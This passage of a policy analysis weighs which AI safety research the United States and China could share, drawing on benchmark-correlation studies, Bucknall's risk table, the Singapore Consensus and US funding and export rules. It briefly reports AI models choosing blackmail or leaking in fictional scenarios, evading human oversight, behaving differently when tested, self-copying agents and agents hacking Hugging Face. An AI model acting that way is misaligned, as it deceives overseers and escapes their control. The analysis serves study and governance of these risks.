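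Safety research may also depend on capability. Supporters of an AI race make this argument, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes while opposing such a race. They say that researchers need strong models to study, because a safety method tested on a weak model may not work on a strong one, and that researchers may also need strong models to help with the work. If they are right, the most useful joint projects would require access to the models that American companies guard most closely.

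Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a laboratory was doing safety or capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator loses little by fixing the division before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. Gan adds that distinguishing the two kinds of research is harder than detecting how much computing power a company has. If Washington and Beijing agreed to spend more on safety, that spending would be hard to verify and might also advance capability.

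### Safety results that give a rival little

These examples are among those with the most spillover. Much safety research removes abilities from a model or only shows that something is wrong with it. Some researchers try to make models forget how to produce pathogens, and others filter such material out of training data. A rival who learned that a popular model flatters its users, or that a particular trick defeats its safeguards, would not learn from that how to build a better one. Ren and colleagues offer the analogy that a person who becomes more resistant to poison does not become noticeably more intelligent.

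What a rival gains from sharing also depends on what it would have had anyway. Researchers published the main work on human feedback, so Chinese developers could have used it even without American collaborators. A joint project gives them something extra only if it passes on unpublished results or practical skill.

If a shared result improves American and Chinese models equally, AI becomes more powerful but the American lead stays about the same. That should reassure officials who mainly worry about the lead, but not those who fear that AI is already advancing too fast to control.

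### Measuring the overlap

Ren's team, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They asked whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for properties such as truthfulness. If they do, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

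The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The team put the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its total on that combination:

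capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. A single score works because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. The score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen.

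Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they have no consistent relationship. Suppose five models have these invented ranks, with 1 the most capable or the safest:

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Resistance to jailbreaks |
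|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. With no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For truthfulness, only A and B differ from their capability ranks, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. In this example a developer could expect to do better on the truthfulness test just by building a stronger model, but not on the jailbreak test.

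The real results were similar. Ren's team treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 0.82 |
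| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
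| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The paper concludes that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. More capable models were better at knowing what is ethical, but they did not behave better in the games, and they were more inclined to flatter their users.

The choice of score can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the average of two parts added together:

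(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. One that is always 90% sure and right 99% of the time is less well calibrated but scores 0.018. The second part of the formula rewards accuracy, so a more capable model can look better calibrated even when it isn't.

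### What a correlation does not show

The paper finds safety tests that a developer can pass by building a more capable model. Someone deciding what to share with China needs to know the reverse, whether a particular piece of safety research would make models more capable. A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't answer that question. More capable models repeat fewer myths, for example, but a technique that stops a model from repeating myths may not make it any better at writing code.

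A more direct approach would be to measure a model's abilities before and after applying a safety technique to it. That would detect improvements in the model, but not what the researchers learned from the work.

A low or negative correlation also doesn't make work safe to share. The biology test has a strongly negative correlation only because its scoring treats a model's ignorance as safety, and its subject is still sensitive. Bucknall's team warns that a precise test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a model with that ability.

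A company that can afford a larger model can probably also afford more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without either causing the other. The results also describe models available by mid-2024, which were far weaker than today's. Ren's team left out some kinds of safety research, such as tools for understanding how a model works internally, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

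### Later studies

Later research supports the main warning but makes a simple list of safe and unsafe topics harder to defend. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from one widely used bias test were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Sometimes the format of the questions mattered more than the subject. An official who approved a joint project because its title included "bias" would therefore know little about what the project measured.

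In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. When the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, models' scores correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised harmless behaviour. R-Judge's official score had a worse problem, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models.

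The same study shows that a handful of models can prove little. With seven models, the researchers saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The invented example above has only five models, so its ranks would be weak evidence even if they were real.

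Further evidence supports Ren's distinction between a model's knowledge and how it tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models make unsafe choices, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Making models more capable will apparently not fix such behaviour, so researchers have to work on it separately. These findings do not show whether the researchers' methods would also make a model more capable.

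### Four risks in four areas of research

Even research with no spillover can be risky to share. Bucknall and colleagues, whose count of joint safety papers appeared earlier, also compared the risks of working with a rival in different areas. They considered four:

- The work could **advance the frontier**, making the most powerful AI systems more powerful still.
- It could **help the rival more**, narrowing the leader's advantage.
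- It could **expose secrets** about something other than AI. A joint study of how AI might attack power stations, for instance, could require each side to describe its own defences.
- It could **enable sabotage**, such as a hidden weakness planted in shared software.

The team applied these to four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Shared standards include agreed safety procedures and a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

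| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Enabling sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system without improving it | Minimal: both sides can limit checks to properties they already know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of chips | Minimal to moderate: a rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
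| Shared standards | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides can keep to what they already know | Minimal: negotiators can leave out sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though governments may push their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them for its own models, though partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
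| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some tests include ways to draw out more ability | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a shared benchmark offers little opening, but access to a model offers more |

Bucknall's team concludes that cooperation is easier on verification and shared standards, but does not advise against it in the other two areas. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area could rate well because little happens in it.

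### How safe are verification and standards?

Verification is attractive because it can be much narrower than an investigation. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector can try to confirm that claim without learning everything else about the model. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others would see.

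Work involving chips is likely to be the hardest to share without sharing capabilities. One way to verify how a company uses its computing power is to build the check into the hardware. Designing such a check could require detailed knowledge of the chips, and Americans might need an export licence to share that knowledge with Chinese colleagues. Some proposed designs would ease this problem because they don't require details of the AI chip itself. Inspectors visiting a data centre could also learn about its security systems.

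A country might also help build a verification system in order to cheat it. Bucknall's team suggests developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws. That should work fairly well for software, which anyone can examine. Openness is less reassuring for chips, because a published design does not prove that a factory followed it.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. It poses a different risk because it could reveal properties the developers did not know about, some of which might help them improve the system. The team judged in 2025 that these methods were still inadequate for language models, so this is mostly a future risk.

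The case for standards is stronger. A procedure based on published knowledge passes on no secrets, and Americans can usually discuss published work without a licence. But standards can do harm if negotiators write them badly or for their own benefit. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese companies have gained from some international telecommunications standards they did much to shape, but regard such misuse as the exception. Two governments could agree that developers must protect model weights without describing how any company does so, but a standard detailed enough to be of much use might reveal weaknesses in existing defences.

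Risk also varies widely within each broad area. A joint test of whether models spread false information would probably reveal less than a joint design for a verification chip, even though evaluations rank as riskier than verification overall in the table. Officials would do better to assess individual projects for the four risks than to approve or ban whole fields.

### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), describes "areas of mutual interest", which are research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors. It compares this to how Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety while competing for customers.

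The document's examples include risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has agreed to act, and a warning that a new system could help criminals around the world, which would let other countries prepare. But it says that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Chinese scientists, one of whom worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List the month before. Everyone took part as an individual, so the document does not commit any company or government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called it "a promising sign", and Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped organise it, said the companies had come because they wanted to share their safety concerns, according to Euronews (2025).

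The aviation comparison is useful, but it makes sharing AI safety research look easier than it is. A safer airliner doesn't give its manufacturer a military advantage, and regulators investigate crashes whether or not manufacturers want to cooperate. AI developers have fewer such obligations, and their governments see AI as a source of military power.

The second edition followed another meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and is slightly more cautious. It says that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". It also redefines areas of mutual interest as those where developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating". The first edition had made the stronger claim that developers would find sharing to be in their own interest.

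There were good reasons for caution about intellectual property. Staff from both Anthropic and Alibaba contributed to the second edition, published in July. Anthropic says Alibaba was distilling Claude on a large scale at the time. The first edition had listed ways to block unwanted distillation as a topic for safety research. Such methods don't necessarily make anyone's models more capable, but an American company would be foolish to explain them to the companies it accuses of distilling its models.

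The Consensus shows that Chinese and American experts can agree on what might be shared. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because it takes the idea of mutual interest largely from Bucknall's paper, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents.

### Is the shareable work worth sharing?

Sceptics can object that the research with the least risk may also do the least good. Standards are easy to share because they contain little that is new. The greatest dangers come from the most advanced models, and studying those dangers usually requires access to the models, unpublished methods or knowledge of weapons. As with permissive action links, more complex technology takes more trust to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, draws the same lesson for AI.

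Verification could be more valuable, since rivals are unlikely to accept limits on AI unless each can check that the other is complying. But much of the technology it needs does not exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, says several technical problems remain unsolved. Researchers from both countries could work on them together, but their work would do little for safety until it succeeded and the governments had an agreement to verify.

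The objection goes too far, however. According to the 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. If so, persuading more companies to use these methods would make a real difference, even without new science.

Ren and colleagues give another reason to think low-risk research can be useful. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, developers will probably make progress on it anyway. Ren's team therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse, such as flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks in the team's own results. Some of the most useful safety research may concern problems that greater capability does not solve, and a rival that learned the solutions might gain little else. This is more hopeful than the inseparability argument, but researchers would have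 to check how much each method also improves capabilities.

### When a rival's accident is everyone's problem

The United States might want to share a safety method even if doing so gives China some additional capability. An escaped Chinese AI agent could harm Americans, and criminals can download a freely available model whichever country it comes from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing a method for containing AI agents would cut the yearly chance of a Chinese AI accident from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would do $500 billion of damage in the United States. Sharing the method would then be worth about $5 billion a year to Americans, and would make sense if China's gain in capability cost the United States less than that. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but a rule that counts only the capability gain ignores the safety benefit.

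Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader version of this argument. Supporters of an AI race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. In the paper's illustration, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The two philosophers reply that these payoffs leave out much of the danger. A country that rushes could lose control of its own AI, or frighten a rival into starting a war to stop it, so even the likely winner should prefer to cooperate. If they are right, Americans have a selfish reason to want Chinese AI to be safe.

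But this argument applies much better to accidents than to deliberate attacks. A system that is safe in the sense of reliably doing what its operator wants is more dangerous in the hands of a hostile army. Owners may also use safer systems more widely, which could cancel some of the reduction in accidents. Whether to share a method therefore depends partly on whether American officials fear China losing control of its AI more than they fear China using it effectively.

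Some research reduces the first danger without adding much to the second. A warning that a certain kind of agent tends to copy itself onto other computers would help a Chinese developer contain it, but would not help an army aim a missile. Research that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably would help both the developer and the army. This is awkward for diplomats, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that reliability is one of the subjects on which American and Chinese documents already broadly agree.

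## How joint AI safety work can be run under security rules

Researchers can also limit what a rival learns by changing how they work together. The simplest way is to discuss only published material, which American export rules do not restrict. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested at a Brookings event in October 2026 that the government talks start similarly, with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public.

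The drawback is that scientists can't mention problems they have seen only in unreleased models, which may be the most urgent ones. Their choice of subject can also reveal information. Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs* that if one side mostly describes AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first side's models have become better at hacking.

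### Topics agreed beforehand

Guest and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for subjects that participants in unofficial US–China meetings could discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build AI with military uses or revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its AI is. A rival that learned this might find a weakness to attack, or act more boldly because it was less uncertain.

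| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National rules | What each country has learned from regulating AI | Which dangers to regulate first, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines, and what agreements or institutions to create | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
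| Keeping dangerous AI from spreading to other countries | When to publish risky research | How companies secure model weights |
| Accidents and misuse | Published research on how they could happen | New dangers seen in unreleased models |
| Technical methods | Keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping them from seeking power, detecting unusual behaviour | Better ways of training models on human feedback |
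| Tests of models | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help with weapons or attacks |

The last row matters because a rival can learn from a test how to draw out a model's knowledge of bioweapons. Guest and Williams found it harder to imagine a rival weaponizing a model's ability to escape its overseers. But they warned that tests for this ability might help people build better AI agents of any kind. That warning looks more serious after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because an agent that can break out of one company's systems can probably break into another's.

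A list of approved topics fails if speakers stray from it, and someone with technical knowledge has to notice when they do. Guest and Williams also did not cover spying that happens around a meeting rather than in it, and they accept that many technical safety ideas will spread some capability anyway. The US–China nuclear laboratory exchange of the 1990s had such a list, and nobody has shown that the exchange leaked weapons secrets, but the list did not protect it from politics.

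### Separate teams, open code and sealed tests

Two groups can agree on a question and a method, do the work separately on their own models and computers, and then exchange results. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, as opposed to collaboration, in which the groups work jointly. Counterintelligence officers fear a chain of events that begins with visitors in laboratories, and coordination keeps visitors out. But the groups pay for much of the work twice and pass on less practical skill. Either group could also report false results, and if their results differ, neither can inspect the other's equipment to find out why.

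Making shared software open source and rewarding people who find flaws guards against a partner hiding one in it. Some government-backed testing tools are already open source, including Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a joint trial, although neither was developed through international cooperation. However, anyone who wants to cheat can see the same code as an inspector. The safeguard also fails if nobody competent examines the code, or if the person who finds a flaw keeps it secret or sells it to a government.

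Sealed test environments instead hide the data in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. One side loads a model, the other loads the test questions, and only the agreed scores come out. An American team could then test a Chinese model without revealing the questions, which the developer might otherwise train the model to answer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that the approach can work. But a surprising score is hard to investigate when nobody can read the answers behind it. A hardware flaw could expose the enclave's contents, and a developer allowed enough attempts might work out some of the questions from the scores. Both sides also have to trust whoever made the chip.

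### Hosting by a third country

Hosting a meeting in a third country avoids some of the trouble at the border. A Chinese scientist doesn't need an American visa to attend a workshop in Singapore, and Beijing's advice against visiting the United States doesn't apply. However, both sides have to travel and follow a third government's rules.

The host could also run a shared computing cluster. Bucknall's team suggests that such a cluster could be used to test methods for checking how partners use computing power, and that each partner would be more likely to notice misuse by another. But large shared facilities can be slow to build. ITER, a fusion project involving rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

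US grant conditions and technology controls still apply when Americans do joint research abroad. Giving a Beijing group remote access to a cluster with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100 chips could require a licence under the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### One project through every gate

Suppose a US university group and a Beijing group want to build a public method for confirming how much computing power a training run used. Governments could use the method to check compliance with an agreement limiting the largest runs. Verification is among the safest areas of AI safety research to share, so this project ought to be one of the easiest to approve.

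The method might start from a common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations for each of the model's learned numbers and each word fragment it reads. A developer declares a model with 70 billion learned numbers, trained on 15 trillion fragments:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If the developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that speed, the run should take about 18 days. If power records show that the cluster was busy for 60 days, the developer still has to explain what it was running for the other 42 days or so. The hard part is getting records that nobody has tampered with.

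| Gate | Partner on no list | Partner at a listed university |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Passes, if no Chinese team member also works for a listed body | Stops under Pentagon rules and the National Science Foundation (NSF) ban |
| Partner's listing | Passes | With private money, usually legal but risky for the university |
| Visas | Depends on where each visitor has studied | A long research visit would probably fail |
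| Export status | Passes, if the team uses public chip data and publishes its work | The same, but material kept private may need a licence |
| Disclosure | Passes, if the Americans report the partnership and any support | The partner's money or titles would bar a key researcher from an NSF grant |
| Publication | Passes | A joint paper from NSF-funded work would probably break the ban |

**Funding.** If the Beijing group works at Beihang University, the project stops here, because Beihang is on the Department of War's Section 1286 list, which NSF has adopted for its own ban. NSF had still not settled its wider grant rules in early December. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the agency had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants, but that research groups still wanted changes to its research security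 policies. Tsinghua as a whole is not on the Section 1286 list, so a Tsinghua group might be allowed, but the university would have to check NSF's other 11 lists too. It would also have to keep checking, because a later listing could stop the project. The July 2026 update added more than 25 institutions, according to the University of Illinois.

A private foundation could pay for the work with Beihang, since NSF's ban on collaboration covers only NSF-funded projects, but Beihang's listing could still deter a university. The Pentagon has warned universities that any research collaboration with an institution on its list could "negatively impact their eligibility" for future federal funding, Times Higher Education reports, so a university with large defence grants might refuse a small private one. A corporate partner could raise the same problem, because the Pentagon added dozens of Chinese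 companies, including AI firms, to its separate Section 1260H list in June, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

A doctoral student from Beijing who wants to spend a year in the American laboratory may be refused a visa under Proclamation 10043, since the State Department does not exempt AI. The project does not require the visit, and the groups can meet online or in Singapore.

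**Export status.** A method that relies on power records and public chip specifications should qualify as fundamental research. It might not qualify if the team built its check into the chip, because that might require controlled design details. The fundamental research exclusion also would not cover an AI company's private training records, so the team should avoid them.

**Disclosure.** The American researchers must report free computing time or paid travel from Beijing. NSF also makes lead researchers certify every year that they do not belong to a malign talent programme, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. The simplest arrangement would be for each side to pay its own costs, as the nuclear laboratories did.

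RPI, an engineering university in New York State, tells researchers in its *General Research Security Requirements* to assume that NSF's ban covers joint papers and the sharing of unpublished results or software. It recommends that they ask the university before submitting any paper with a listed co-author.

Work with a listed partner is most likely to be allowed if it is redesigned so that the two groups work in parallel and in public. The Americans publish their method and code under their own grant and invite anyone to break them. The Beijing group tests the code on its own computers and publishes what it finds. The two groups write no joint papers and exchange no private drafts, money or students. NSF has not defined collaboration, so the Americans should ask in writing whether they may answer a public bug report from Beihang. They would lose the conversations in which engineers explain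 why something failed, but a method that a rival has openly tried to defeat might be more convincing than one the two groups built together.

### Rules by topic, institution or nationality

The project with Beihang had a harmless subject but stopped because the partner worked there. A rule based on topic would have allowed it, while a rule based on nationality would have stopped it even if the partner had worked at an unlisted institution. As an invented example, suppose researchers propose 1,000 joint projects, 20 of which would leak something valuable. Listed institutions take part in 400 of the projects, including 12 of the 20 that would leak.

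| Rule | Leaks stopped | Harmless projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped per leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese partners | 20 | 980 | 49 |
| No listed institutions | 12 | 388 | 32 |
| Good review by topic | 14 | 49 | 3.5 |
| Poor review by topic | 8 | 294 | 37 |

A ban by nationality stops the most leaks but also does the most damage. Topic review is much better than either a nationality ban or a list-based ban when the reviewers are competent, but incompetent reviewers can make it worse than a list-based ban. No study has compared these three kinds of rule, so the choice among them rests on indirect evidence.

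Nationality rules look like the worst option. They would have kept Linwei Ding out of Google, but they would also exclude a large share of the top AI researchers in the United States, and a university that accepts them can lose the fundamental research exclusion.

Rules based on lists of institutions are easy for the government to apply, since an official only has to look up a name. They create more work for universities, which the law firm Steptoe advises to review NSF applications centrally instead of letting professors prepare them on their own. The lists also match AI risks poorly. Tsinghua's policy centre, which is on the Section 1286 list, held talks with Brookings that helped prepare for the two governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. An American with a defence grant could therefore be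 barred from joint research with people who discuss how to prevent AI accidents, while that list would not bar joint research with Tsinghua engineers who train models.

Topic rules most directly address the harm that officials want to prevent. The nuclear exchange is the best evidence that they can work, but it involved a handful of well-staffed projects, which are much easier to supervise than thousands of university papers. Reviewers would also have to examine more than a project's title.

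Funders would probably do best to review projects by topic and use the lists to decide which ones need a closer look. A project with a listed partner would then get a second review, and funders would refuse only work on subjects such as chip design or weapons tests. This would need more expert staff than funders now have, and NSF stopped reviewing individual collaborations partly to reduce paperwork.

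### The case for relying on published results

A sceptic could argue that joint projects are unnecessary because Chinese and American researchers can already read each other's papers, repeat the experiments and publish corrections. Joint projects add the exchange of unpublished results and practical skills, which are the most likely to leak. Without such projects, universities would avoid the legal work, and Chinese-born researchers would avoid the suspicion that contacts with Beijing can attract.

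This argument is strong for most safety research but weaker where companies keep their findings to themselves, because there is nothing to read. Papers also come out too slowly to help with an AI incident that is already crossing borders, and they don't build working relationships. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says its dialogue with Tsinghua explored problems before the governments had settled their positions, although Brookings is judging its own project.

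Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the October event that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits. He suggested work on models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong approach for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

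If governments eventually want limits on AI, joint work adds most in verification. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a check on Chinese companies that only Americans had designed and tested. By contrast, a technique that stops a model from flattering its users works equally well whoever invented it, so publishing a paper is enough. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits, which helped them make progress on arms-control agreements.
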